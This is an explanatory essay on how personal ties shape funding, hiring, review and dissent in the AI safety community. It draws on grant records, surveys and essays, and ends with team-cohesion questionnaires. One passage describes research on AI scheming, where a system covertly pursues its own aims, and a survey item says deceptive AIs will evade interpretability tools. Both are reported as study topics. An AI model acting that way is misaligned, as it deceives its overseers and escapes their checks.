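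Government institutes differ most clearly in how they hire. Some posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a specific degree, and officials can't waive these requirements for friends. The UK and US institutes date from 2023 and the European AI Office from 2024, so their staff have had little time to build a shared social life at work. The three had about 135 people in the 2025 count, or one in eight of the total. However, their first staff can bring friendships from earlier jobs in the older community. Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US institute, founded the Alignment Research Center and used to work at OpenAI.

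Remote newcomers have the weakest personal ties, but they can build a reputation online through their work. To join the Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must earn "significant trust" from its members, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment research on LessWrong. A job in alignment isn't enough. This rewards work over friendship, though existing members decide which work is good. Someone in Jakarta who shares their assumptions and style of argument has a fair chance of being heard, but an equally able researcher with a different background might not know which assumptions to address.

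### Should AI safety separate from effective altruism?

People in both movements disagree about whether AI safety should become a separate field with its own student groups, conferences and funders. The disagreement is partly about reputation. In 2022, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into effective-altruist and longtermist causes, including AI safety, through his company's Future Fund. The company went bankrupt within the year and the fund dissolved. Researchers with no interest in effective altruism could then have to explain a scandal unrelated to their work.

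The stronger argument for separating AI safety from effective altruism is that a separate field could recruit more widely. A person can want to prevent an AI disaster without accepting the rest of effective altruism, such as its way of comparing charities or its concern for the far future. If people have to go through effective-altruist groups to get a job in the field, some equally able candidates will give up because they feel out of place. Saphra compares academics' suspicion of the field to what people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Ahmed asks whether accepting one part of the framework locks people into all of it. Members of a separate field would also be less likely to share the same friends and blind spots.

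Opponents can argue that the field would risk losing funding. Effective-altruist donors and groups supported AI safety when few others would, and they still pay for much of it. Coefficient Giving alone has spent more than $205 million on the transition to advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer. MATS and other training programmes also depend on a small circle of like-minded donors. Government research agencies have shown limited interest in alignment, so there is no obvious replacement. Adopting a new name while keeping the same funders would change little, and might make the remaining connections harder for outsiders to see.

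Separation from effective altruism could also remove a useful source of doubt. Effective altruists are supposed to compare causes and move their money if something else would do more good. Many don't live up to this, but the principle gives them a respectable reason to ask whether a safety programme is worth funding at all. In a field made up only of people who have already chosen AI safety, that question can sound disloyal. Separation might therefore make the community less dependent on friendship but more likely to miss flaws in its shared assumptions.

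The effect of any separation would depend largely on what was separated. New student groups and conferences could bring in people who don't fit the older culture, but they wouldn't end existing friendships or change who sits on a grant panel. New funders would probably do more, because a researcher turned down by one circle could apply to another. Some separation is already happening without anyone deciding on it. LessWrong was where 39% of EA Survey respondents first heard of effective altruism in 2014, but its share had fallen below 10% by 2024, and AI safety now also recruits through fellowships, universities and governments. The people at the centre are likely to change more slowly than the people arriving, because senior researchers are scarce and newcomers need them as mentors.

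## Where do personal ties enter funding, hiring and review?

In a small field, the people who award grants, hire staff and review research often know the people they are judging. An outsider who sees a funder's housemate receive a grant may conclude that friendship led to a bad grant. That conclusion assumes that the two had a personal tie, that the tie influenced the decision, and that the decision was worse as a result. A shared address establishes the tie. Whether it influenced the decision depends on what the funder would have done with the same proposal from a stranger. Whether the decision was worse depends on what would have been decided otherwise, because a biased decision can still be better than the alternative.

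### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In the best-documented case, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit, in March 2017. Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other member. *OpenAI General Support* (2017), the funder's public account of the grant, discloses that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

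Open Philanthropy had personal ties to OpenAI, but it is less clear whether they influenced its funding decision. Its stated reasons were that it wanted to be closely involved with one of the few companies at the front of AI research, and that it expected OpenAI to be extraordinarily important if transformative AI came soon. A funder with no ties to OpenAI could have had the same reasons.

But the account also lists "informal relationships" between the two staffs as an advantage because they would help communication. It says Open Philanthropy identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates largely on the views of its technical advisers, but it doesn't name those advisers or say whether anyone with a tie stepped aside. If Amodei and Christiano were among them, OpenAI's own researchers helped to rank OpenAI. That would have been a conflict of interest even without the shared house, and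 the professional tie may have mattered more.

It is harder still to tell whether these ties made the decision worse. Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did. OpenAI has become as important as the grant's supporters expected, but that doesn't show the money or the board seat made it safer. Someone who thinks OpenAI's growth has made the world more dangerous may consider the grant a mistake, but it would be just as much a mistake without Karnofsky's personal ties. To blame the ties, you'd need some reason to think a panel without them would have chosen better.

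### What the funder does now

In August 2017, five months after the grant, the funder stopped publishing such ties by default, though staff still had to disclose them to the people who approve grants. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some public disclosures had intruded on the privacy of staff and grantees, and that ruling out every grant with a personal connection would mean passing over some of its best opportunities. The funder removed most of the old disclosures from its website and left a few, such as those people had already discussed in public. The OpenAI disclosure is one of the few that remained, so we can't infer from it how common or how close such ties usually were.

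Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* now requires everyone who investigates grants to keep a list of relationships that could create a conflict, and to update it at least once a year. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and mentees, and anyone who supports the investigator financially. The legal team then recommends whether the investigator should tell the other approvers, work with an independent reviewer, or step away from the grant, depending partly on whether another suitable reviewer is available. The policy's public summary doesn't mention publishing the ties behind individual grants.

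The policy also now discourages staff from sitting on grantees' boards, because a board member owes loyalty to the organisation she helps to run. Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board, a central benefit of the 2017 grant, was this kind of arrangement. The policy still allows exceptions.

### Disclose, or step aside?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million, between 2017 and its closure in 2026. *Request for Feedback* (2020) set out a draft of its conflict-of-interest rules in unusual detail. For example, a fund manager who had been on more than three dates with an applicant would have to disclose this, even years later. Under the draft, the fund preferred publishing a tie to removing the person who had it from the decision, while Coefficient Giving settles each case internally.

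| | LTFF draft, 2020 | Coefficient Giving, current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Partner or close family | Grounds for stepping aside | Investigator discloses, legal team recommends a response |
| Housemate | Manager may vote, but the fund publishes the tie if it makes the grant | Not listed by name, but staff must list any other interest that may conflict |
| Close friend | Manager discloses and may vote | Investigator discloses, legal team recommends a response |
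| Ordinary friend | No duty to disclose | Not listed |
| What the public learns | Several kinds of tie, when a manager votes despite them | The general rules |

The draft defined a close friend as someone with whom the manager spent about four hours a month alone or in a small group. It also suggested that managers consider disclosing a relationship if they had been through something intense with the applicant, such as a long meditation retreat, or expected to find it unusually hard to reject them. The last criterion comes closest to measuring influence directly, because a manager may barely speak to a housemate but feel unable to refuse someone who once helped her through a bad year.

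Several people who replied thought the draft was too lenient. They wanted managers to step aside when a close friend applied. They pointed out that a manager who doesn't vote can still tell her colleagues what she knows, and that her colleagues would also have to look into the application themselves.

The draft's defenders answered that often only one or two managers understood a project well enough to judge it, and that these managers were also the most likely to know the applicant. The managers worked part-time and could rarely give a grant more than an hour of the whole group's attention. If the expert recused herself, her colleagues would either drop the application or take her word for it, in which case she would still influence the decision without being named in the vote. The fund's later internal rules nevertheless made recusal the default, but allowed a manager with a conflict of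 interest to evaluate an application when the alternative was no evaluation or a much worse one.

An invented example shows what this disagreement depends on. A hundred applications come from friends of the only manager who understands their subject. Of the proposed projects, 30 are good and the rest are weak. Without any bias, she would fund 27 good projects and 7 weak ones. Because she likes the applicants, she funds the same 27 good projects but 28 weak ones. Her colleagues know less about the subject and would fund 15 good projects and 14 weak ones. Each grant costs one unit, and weak projects return nothing.

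| Who decides | Good projects funded | Weak projects funded | Net gain if good projects return 10 times their cost | Net gain if they return twice their cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager, without bias | 27 | 7 | 236 | 20 |
| The manager, with bias | 27 | 28 | 215 | −1 |
| Her colleagues | 15 | 14 | 121 | 1 |

Friendship makes the manager's decisions worse. But if good projects return ten times their cost, having her colleagues decide instead loses far more than her bias does. The two losses are equal at a return of about 2.2 times cost, and below that she should step aside. The example assumes that the colleagues have no good use for the money they save, which favours keeping her. It also explains why funders who expect a few grants to make up for all the failures tend to resist strict rules on stepping aside. They may be right, but only if the conflicted person knows much more than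 anyone else, and she is badly placed to judge whether she does.

### Grant rounds in 2025 and 2026

Recent rounds partly show how these rules work in practice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that twelve evaluators on three separate tracks recommended $34.33 million in grants from the investor Jaan Tallinn. Two of the six main-track evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were leaders of MIRI. MIRI received $1,561,000 on the Freedom Track's recommendation, about 11% of that track's total, but only $46,000 on the main track's recommendation, or 0.3% of its total.

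You'd expect a gap like this if Bourgon and Soares had stood aside. In an earlier round, evaluators with a conflict could answer questions about an organisation but couldn't recommend money for it. But the 2025 announcement doesn't report who stood aside, and the other four evaluators on the main track may have preferred other projects. The breakdown by track makes favouritism less likely than MIRI's total of $1,607,000 and the list of evaluators alone might suggest.

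Personal ties can also prevent an applicant from getting funded. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), from a blog popular among rationalists, reports that 42 of 654 applications received funding. It lists "complicated conflicts of interest" among the reasons some great ideas were not funded, but does not give the number of such cases. A study of successful applicants alone would miss them.

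The LTFF's closure also raised a conflict of interest. According to *Closing the LTFF* (2026), most of the remaining money will go through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform started by Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers. Lightcone waived its fees on this money to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The waiver removes a financial motive, but a manager could still favour applicants he likes.

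The platform opens some personal judgements to scrutiny. According to its launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), funders choose which evaluators to trust and can read or watch their debates. Evaluators normally earn 2% of the money they direct, decide who may see their evaluations, and can't block one another's grants. An evaluator who overrates a friend may therefore face criticism from colleagues and lose funders' trust, but nobody on the platform can veto the recommendation. This works as a check only if someone who knows the project well enough to object reads the evaluation.

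EA Funds, which housed the LTFF, has started a Transformative AI Fund to take over much of the LTFF's work. The new fund will have full-time staff, which weakens the old argument that nobody has time to look into a conflicted colleague's case. It also promises quarterly public reports on what it funds and why, though its launch post doesn't set out conflict rules. Giving What We Can, a group that advises donors, says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that the Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an outside evaluation, planned for early 2027.

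None of this shows how often friendship changes a funding decision. Comparing the success rates of friends and strangers wouldn't show it either, because grantmakers may befriend able people, and their friends may know better what the funder wants. The most informative comparison would be between proposals that were only just funded. If friends face a lower bar, their projects in this group should turn out worse than those of strangers.

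### Hiring for shared values

In 2017, Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us". Effective altruists often use "value-aligned" for people who share their aims and their way of reasoning about how to do good. The researcher Carla Zoe Cremer argued in a 2020 essay, *Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists*, that selecting people for value alignment could do long-term harm.

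Cremer argued that because nobody is sure how to do the most good, a movement that tries will make mistakes and depends on people who notice them. Colleagues who agree on fundamentals work together efficiently, but they are likely to think alike and to hold assumptions that none of them has examined. Over time, the movement gets less of the criticism it needs. She thought hierarchy and a reverence for intelligence made this problem worse in effective altruism by adding to the pressure to agree.

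The best reply is that shared goals make coordination easier. No manager can write down everything a good evaluator should do. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous will follow up an odd result that isn't on her list, while one who only wants the salary may run just the listed tests, so someone has to check her work more closely. Organisations that want the same outcome can also share unfinished results without spending a month on a contract.

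Cremer accepts that value alignment among staff is efficient in the short term, so the dispute is over whether that efficiency outweighs the mistakes a more varied staff would have caught. The answer probably differs by job. An accountant doesn't need a view about AI risk. Shared goals are more useful in someone who chooses a laboratory's research agenda, because that person is harder to supervise, but that person's blind spots also do more damage.

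What employers mean by values also matters. Open Philanthropy gave two easily confused reasons for wanting to work with OpenAI: the organisations had "shared values", but also "different starting assumptions and biases". An employer could look for the same combination in a candidate, such as someone who cares a great deal about preventing an AI disaster but thinks the team's main research programme is a waste of time. Such a candidate would add to the team's task cohesion without adding to its shared errors.

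Selecting for alignment may build any of the three bonds. An interviewer who asks what a candidate did when her results didn't hold up is looking for commitment to the work. One who favors a candidate for having read the right essays and using the right vocabulary is selecting for group identification, or at least for the ability to display it. One who relies on a friend's recommendation, or on whether he would enjoy having dinner with the candidate, is probably adding to social cohesion.

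AI safety employers don't seem to publish how many people they hire through referrals, or how those people perform compared with other recruits. Job adverts give only a hint of what employers want. In 2026 EA Funds advertised for someone to help run its new fund, and said it cared most about initiative and knowing the field well enough to have independent views. An insider could get an interview for such a job with the help of a referral and still be the best candidate.

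### Who checks the research?

Much AI safety research first appears on forums, where the author's friends may be among the first to comment. Some critics within effective altruism think the community relies too heavily on this kind of review. Their argument starts from the rule that if many people have tried about as hard as you to answer a question, their consensus is more likely to be right than your reasoning.

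They apply the rule to practical sociological questions, such as how to run an organisation, whom to hire and how to check research. Governments, companies and universities have long wanted good answers to these questions and have learned from many failures. Experience helps more here than clever reasoning from first principles. A small movement that invents its own norms should therefore expect them to be worse than the conventional ones, even if nobody can refute the arguments for them.

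The conventional safeguard for research is peer review, in which independent experts examine a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. On this view, forum comments are a poor substitute. Commenters may not be experts and can't stop publication, so an author can ignore a serious objection in a thread that few people will read. Most commenters also share the community's assumptions. A post can make a claim seem worth investigating, discussion can make it seem plausible, and other researchers can soon be building on it although nobody has tested it.

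The critics argue that researchers can investigate a surprising claim that would matter if it were true, while funders and governments wait for peer-reviewed work before acting on it. This is their answer to the objection that strict reliance on peer review would have stopped the field before it began, when most academics thought alignment was a fringe subject.

A better reply is that the general rule may not apply, because universities and journals have tried hard to solve a somewhat different problem. Their procedure has to work across many subjects and help with appointments, and it can take a year, whereas an AI company may need to know by next month whether a safety test works. Customs can also survive because careers depend on them, whether or not they are the best way to find errors. So the popularity of peer review is some evidence that it works, but weaker evidence that it is the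 best way to check urgent work on new AI models.

The need for speed doesn't justify relying on forum discussion, since an author could pay two outside specialists to examine a result within a fortnight. A journal doesn't guarantee independence either, because an editor who sends an alignment paper to three alignment researchers may choose people who trained together and share the same blind spot. But the critics are right to want something that peer review often provides and a circle of friends usually doesn't, which is a reader who doesn't share the author's premises and whose objections the author has to answer.

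In the conflict-of-interest rules it adopted for moderators, the EA Forum (2025) describes the community as "fairly densely connected" and assumes that a moderator will often know someone in a dispute. The closer the tie, the stronger the case for another moderator to take over, though the first can usually still give an opinion. The rules cover moderation, but ordinary readers' votes and comments decide which research gets attention, and these readers can support a friend's post without disclosing the friendship. A forum could test how much this matters by hiding authors' names on a random half of new posts and comparing the votes.

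## Do personal ties suppress disagreement among AI safety researchers?

Some AI safety researchers say that they or their colleagues hold back criticism, and there is survey evidence that researchers in the field misjudge one another's views. But they also disagree openly about many things, and no study has shown that friendship makes them withhold criticism.

### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence would be a gap between what researchers say in private and what they say in front of colleagues. If they gave a safety plan a 30% chance of working when polled anonymously but a 60% chance at a meeting, something about the meeting probably changed their answers. Other evidence would be researchers criticising their friends' papers less than equally weak papers by strangers, or reporting that they kept a doubt to themselves to avoid upsetting someone.

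Agreement among AI safety researchers doesn't by itself show that personal ties suppress disagreement. People who have read the same evidence may have reached the same conclusion, and a field also attracts people who already agree with it. Suppose 1,000 students hear the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, and 300 find it convincing. If 60% of those 300 and 5% of the other 700 go into AI safety, the field gains 180 people who accept the argument and 35 who don't. About 84% of the newcomers then accept it, without anyone suppressing disagreement.

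To show that friendship suppresses disagreement, a study would have to rule out other reasons for silence. A junior researcher may say nothing about a flawed plan because its author is her friend, because he is her boss, or because her employer vets what she publishes. The gap between researchers' private and public views would have to be wider among close friends than among other colleagues of the same rank at the same employer.

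The audience also matters, since a researcher may be embarrassed to give worried colleagues a low estimate of the risk or a journalist a high one. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an earlier survey, suggested that publicity might select for lower estimates. If so, the gap would reflect outside pressure at least as much as pressure from friends within the community.

### Disagreement among the field's leaders

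The Summit on Existential Security is a small event for leading figures in work on existential risk, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. In February 2026 the organisers surveyed attendees, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, but estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

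Respondents agreed more about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median respondent thought there was an even chance of it by 2033. The middle half of answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045.

A group that punished dissent about the level of risk would be unlikely to produce answers from 5% to 95%. The narrower range of dates is harder to interpret. One commenter compared it with a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. He estimated from a graph that the middle half of their predicted dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to after 2120. That survey was older and asked about a more demanding milestone, but selection must explain part of the difference, since few people who think AGI is a century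 away would choose to work on its dangers.

On average, respondents also leaned very slightly towards spending less on the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, the field's original concern (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2). They were much keener on work to stop people from using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state (+0.78).

This result started a dispute in the comments. One critic argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared the views of one cluster, which he thought accounted for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He said the organisers then recommended memos in which prominent members of the cluster called for more attention to human takeovers, polled the attendees, and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. He also thought the question was ambiguous, because some people may have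 assumed that more resources for one risk would mean less for another.

The organiser accepted that an event on existential risk selects people who worry about it, and that some attendees had read the memos before answering. But attendees' votes soon determined which memos appeared first, and many people had probably completed the survey before reading any. The organiser had also run it partly because people already disagreed about where the money should go.

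Another commenter named five schools of thought, including MIRI's, the campaign to pause AI development, and academic machine learning. He suggested checking whether the organisers had invited each school's few strongest critics of the consensus, and guessed that the event would do neither very well nor very badly on this measure. An attendee thought about half of the five schools were decently represented.

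If the critic is right, who was invited and what they read produced the agreement on human takeovers, without anyone having to withhold disagreement. Personal ties could still affect who gets invited, and excluding a critic suppresses disagreement more thoroughly than social pressure at the event. The survey can't show whether personal ties affected the invitations. It also omits attendees who didn't want their answers shared, and they may have held the least popular views.

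### A private panel and an online poll

Another 2026 survey, reported in CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?*, looks more like a comparison of private and public opinion. CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning) wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. It first asked 14 researchers to respond privately to 14 statements, then put these and one more to EA Forum readers, who cast 1,444 votes. It scored answers from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree).

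The two groups differed most over s-risks, the possibility that AI leads to suffering on an astronomical scale. The panel leaned towards thinking that, at the margin, work on s-risks matters more than work on existential risks (+1.2), while forum readers leaned against this view (−1.2). 84% of forum voters agreed that deceptive AIs will evade the tools researchers use to inspect their inner workings, but the panel was almost evenly split (+0.4).

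The gap over s-risks probably reflects whom CaML asked rather than what people say in private. Different people answered each time, and the panel was unusual. A commenter pointed out that about five of its 14 members worked mainly on animal welfare or the possible sentience of AI. Others also focused on suffering, although far fewer than half of the leading alignment researchers work on such questions. CaML accepted the criticism.

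Some of the disagreement was also about what words meant. Forum voters were widely divided over whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, but both sides could be right. Those who agreed seem to have meant that the community gives it too little attention for its moral importance, while those who disagreed seem to have meant that the community gives it more attention than most people would.

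CaML's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, a post inviting forum readers to vote, mentions that many people CaML had talked to had very different intuitions about where the community stands. Some of them must therefore be wrong about what others in the field think.

### Misjudging colleagues

An older survey measured such mistakes. In spring 2024 AE Studio, a company that also works on alignment, recruited about 125 alignment researchers, mostly through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, respondents first rated how much they agreed with a series of statements, then how much they thought the alignment community as a whole agreed.

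Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, but they wrongly predicted their colleagues did. They also thought their colleagues saw making AI more capable and making it safe as incompatible goals, when most respondents rejected that view. They underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives. In each case, respondents imagined their colleagues as more alarmed or stricter than those colleagues actually were.

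This looks like pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what others think because private views go unspoken. For example, a researcher who expects AGI in fifteen years hears mainly from people who expect it in three, and concludes that hers is a minority view. She doesn't mention it, so the next person gets the same false impression. People can also misread silence about a person. According to ratorthodox, in *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend*, well-respected friends have found that if they don't publicly criticise someone in AI safety, many effective altruists and rationalists assume they greatly admire that person.

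But people can misjudge their colleagues' views even if nobody hides them. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers expect AGI within five years and write about it four times a month, while the other 70 write about their expectations once a month. Each month, readers will see 120 posts from the first group and 70 from the second, so 30% of the researchers will have written 63% of the posts. This explanation fits well with the survey's free responses, in which researchers described the community as small, insular and too strongly influenced by a few thought leaders.

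Community members may also assume that their peers agree with the largest funders. AE Studio also surveyed about 250 effective altruists, and they too overestimated how promising their peers considered work on AI and other existential risks. They predicted an average rating of 4.43 out of 5, but the actual average was 3.84. AE Studio noticed that the causes with the most funding matched these predictions better than they matched respondents' actual views.

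The third possibility is that the predictions were more accurate than they looked. One commenter had given up on the survey because it was long and some of its questions didn't interest him. He suspected that those who finished it were more junior and less involved than the people most readers would call alignment researchers. If he was right, and senior researchers expected AGI sooner, respondents may have correctly predicted the views of a community that the sample didn't represent. AE Studio replied that about 80% of its respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for over a year. This shows that they were real researchers, but not that they shared the views of those who didn't respond.

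The same respondents were very good at predicting which research directions their colleagues found promising. Research choices show up in papers and job titles, while a moderate view about timelines may not be recorded anywhere. This supports the idea that people misjudge what they can't observe, but it isn't evidence that friendship causes the errors. AE Studio's analysis didn't compare researchers who had many friends in the field with those who had few. In such a comparison, the best-connected researchers should make the smallest errors if friends speak frankly to each other, but do no better than the rest, or even worse, if friendship makes people hide their doubts.

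### Who keeps quiet, and about what

A few people describe how friendship could keep researchers silent. In a LessWrong discussion of whether safety researchers should oppose their own companies' projects, one commenter thought the hardest part would be the awkwardness of telling people you are very close to that they should shut down a project they have worked hard on. The commenter expected this to be harder than giving up money or glory. This is a plausible guess from someone who knows the community, but it isn't a report of something that happened.

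Power may also suppress disagreement. A member of the effective altruism community who had worked in funding wrote that funders still made him very nervous, even though he knew many of them personally. His personal ties may not have caused this nervousness. He thought the people who could offer the best criticism generally stayed quiet, and that those who spoke up often had less to lose. He added that criticising people in public is even more awkward if you have power over them. A funder may therefore stay quiet about a weak project out of kindness to the grantee.

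Employers can also keep private doubts out of public view. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A researcher under such a system might share her doubts with friends but not publish them. A large gap between her private and public views in a survey would then reflect her employer's caution, not pressure from her friends.

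In *“Prestige Tax”*, James-Hartree (2026) asks junior and mid-level staff at AI safety organisations to complete an anonymous four-minute survey about what they withhold and why, including basic questions, technical disagreements and complaints about how the organisation is run. Citing research on other workplaces, James-Hartree argues that rank is the strongest predictor of who speaks up, and that new employees start out candid but learn to keep quiet within a year. No results seem to be public yet. The answers would be useful, but because the survey is aimed at less senior staff, it is more likely to detect fear of senior colleagues than reluctance to disagree among friends of equal standing.

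Still, people in AI safety often criticise each other openly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, "misguided". He attributed this enthusiasm to Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers associated with them. Supporters of a pause in AI development argue publicly with people who would rather influence the companies from inside. So members can attack a popular research programme and its funders, at least when they run their own organisation. These disputes are weaker evidence about whether a junior researcher could make the same criticism of her housemate.

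### The cost of changing one's mind

A person can also avoid an awkward doubt by not letting it fully form. *Should there be a community around EA?*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that effective altruism encourages this by being both a cause and a community. When the same community provides a person's friends, partner, job and grant, losing standing in it puts all of them at risk.

The essay applies this to AI. If you or your friends had just received a grant to work on existential risk from AI, it would be inconvenient to stop believing the risk was serious. An independent AI safety researcher may also have good prospects within the movement but poor ones outside it. In a reply to a comment, the author adds that people whose main community is a chess club can gain status by getting better at chess. But if your friends judge you by the impact of your work, you have a reason to work on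 whatever topic they currently think is most important.

Personal ties could plausibly suppress disagreement, but the essay's testimony is about deference, which doesn't depend on friendship. One anonymous member complains that when a highly respected person changes their mind, many others quickly follow. Another says that people adopt the views of a group they assume has thought everything through. People can defer to someone they've never met, and identifying with a group may be enough to make them want to.

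The essay also notes that polyamory, meditation and certain styles of conversation are unusually common among effective altruists and rationalists, although they have nothing to do with doing good. According to the essay, this suggests that members have influenced each other more than the evidence warrants, though the movement may also attract people who already had these tastes. Even if members did pick up these habits from their friends, they may still disagree with them about AI.

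One reader replied that without effective altruism, separate communities would form around global poverty, animals and AI safety, each more homogeneous than the current movement and perhaps more prone to groupthink. This is a good objection to splitting the movement, but it doesn't address the worry about dependence, because doubters would have less to lose if most of their friends were elsewhere. Another reader thought that less drastic measures, such as prizes for criticism, could deal with groupthink. The author answered that such contests only help if the entries can change people's minds about fundamentals, rather than just letting everyone feel open-minded.

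Commitment to past work, like friendship, could suppress disagreement. A commenter on *Opinionated take on EA and AI safety* suspects a sunk-cost fallacy. Effective altruists might now find it very hard to turn against AI companies because Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI and many of them had joined the companies' safety teams. A researcher on one of these teams would be reluctant to conclude that her five years of work had made things worse, even if she had no personal ties to her colleagues.

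*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) warns of a related bias in research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims. It compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, when researchers grew attached to the animals and had few safeguards against seeing what they hoped to see. In a passage that Transformer quotes, it says that a small set of overlapping authors from a "tight-knit community" wrote most of the papers claiming to find scheming. It concludes that bias and groupthink are a constant risk.

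The paper infers this risk from who the researchers are and what they believe, but doesn't show that any of them withheld a doubt. Its historical example is partly encouraging, because Herb Terrace, who overturned the ape research, had been one of the enthusiasts. He had hoped to take his chimpanzee, Nim, to Africa as an interpreter. He then recorded every interaction between Nim and his trainers, analysed the signs statistically, and published the negative results. His affection for Nim and years of work didn't stop him, but he needed a method that could prove him wrong.

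An anonymous poll wouldn't detect this kind of bias, since people who have talked themselves out of a doubt will sincerely report having none. Following the same people over time would be more informative, since it could show whether their estimates of the risk change when a grant ends or they move to a city where they know nobody in the field.

### What dependence and isolation add

Some groups on the edge of the rationalist community show what can happen when people depend on one circle for nearly everything. Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in August 2025, draws on interviews with ten people who had been associated with such groups, including Leverage Research, an independent research organisation, and Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival. The article also covers the Zizians, a loose group linked to six violent deaths.

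At Leverage, researchers lived together and mostly socialised and dated within the group. The organisation handled their meals, transport and post, and it stepped in when they had mental health crises. Some people who left found themselves helpless outside. Disagreement can damage any friendship, but a researcher in this position could also lose her home, her income and the people who would have helped her find new ones. One of Brennan's sources, who knew members of many dysfunctional groups, thought that an important difference between those who had good and bad experiences was whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave.

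Isolation also deprives doubters of other opinions. At Leverage, research groups kept their work secret even from each other, so the healthier ones couldn't act as a check on the rest. At Black Lotus, the leader dealt with objections by asking several followers what they thought and sending one who agreed with him to talk to the dissenter. If each follower has only a 25% chance of siding with him, he will find at least one supporter among four about 68% of the time (1 − 0.75^4). The dissenter hears only from that supporter and doesn't learn whether the other three agreed with her.

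The kind of work a group did also seems to have mattered. Brennan found that groups tended to be healthier when they had tasks in the outside world, such as learning to program or writing papers for publication. Within Leverage, a team that helped launch a cryptocurrency was more functional than those that spent ten hours at a time analysing one another's minds. An external task gives members something other than the group's approval to judge themselves by. This fits the laboratory finding that commitment to the task is the safer form of cohesion. However, people who were already coping well may have chosen the practical projects.

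Friendship and isolation don't explain everything in these cases. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that people's beliefs were the main cause of the trouble. One man accused of a killing connected with the Zizians seems to have had little contact with their central figure beyond reading her blog.

These groups are also very unrepresentative of AI safety researchers. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, says some of those groups apparently did no harm, and calls the rationalist community as a whole "remarkably functional". Many members were poor, unemployed, traumatised or mentally ill when they joined, and few of the groups' activities resembled AI research. Brennan chose the groups because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often close ties lead to trouble. Brennan is also a rationalist, whose interviewees included former partners and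 the father of a child's best friend. These ties probably made interviewees more candid, but may also have made some conclusions harder for Brennan to reach.

A typical AI safety researcher with a salary, her own flat and published papers is in a much stronger position than the people Brennan describes. Someone on a short grant who has moved to Berkeley, rents a room from a colleague and knows nobody else in the city is closer to their situation. Even if she is no fonder of her colleagues than the first researcher is of hers, she would lose far more by falling out with them.

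## How can a team measure its cohesion and protect its decisions?

A team can start by asking its members whether friendship or the work holds it together. It can then change how it makes decisions. Experiments have tested some of the possible changes, though not on AI safety researchers.

### The Group Environment Questionnaire

The best-known measure comes from sport. Carron, Widmeyer and Brawley (1985), in *The Development of an Instrument to Assess Cohesion in Sport Teams*, presented an 18-item questionnaire that they had tried on two samples of athletes. Some items are about the social side of the team and others about its task. Within each group, some items ask what the respondent personally gets from the team (individual attraction), and others ask how united she thinks the whole team is (group integration). This gives four scales:

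| Scale | Items | Typical statement |
|---|---|---|
| Individual attraction, social | 5 | I enjoy the team's social activities |
| Individual attraction, task | 4 | I am happy with how much I get to play |
| Group integration, social | 4 | The team would like to spend time together in the off season |
| Group integration, task | 5 | Members have similar ambitions for the team's results |

Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). The social cohesion score is the average rating of the nine statements about social matters, and the task cohesion score is the average of the nine about the task.

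Twelve of the original items were negative, such as "I do not enjoy being part of the social activities of this team". *Psychometric Evaluation of the Norwegian Versions of the Modified Group Environment Questionnaire* (Haugen, Peters and colleagues, 2021) reports that three of the four scales became more reliable when other researchers reworded these items positively. However, the answers of someone who ticks 8 for every item without reading them now look like those of a committed member.

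### Adapting it for a research team

Some items need new wording because evaluators have no playing time or off season. In *A Multi-Dimensional Approach to the Group Cohesion*, Chang and Bordia adapted the nine group-integration items for 80 psychology students, who worked in groups of three or four on a five-week project. They changed "off season" to "outside of work hours" and replaced references to winning games with references to project outcomes. A research team could replace the item about playing time with one about whether members are happy with their part in the evaluations.

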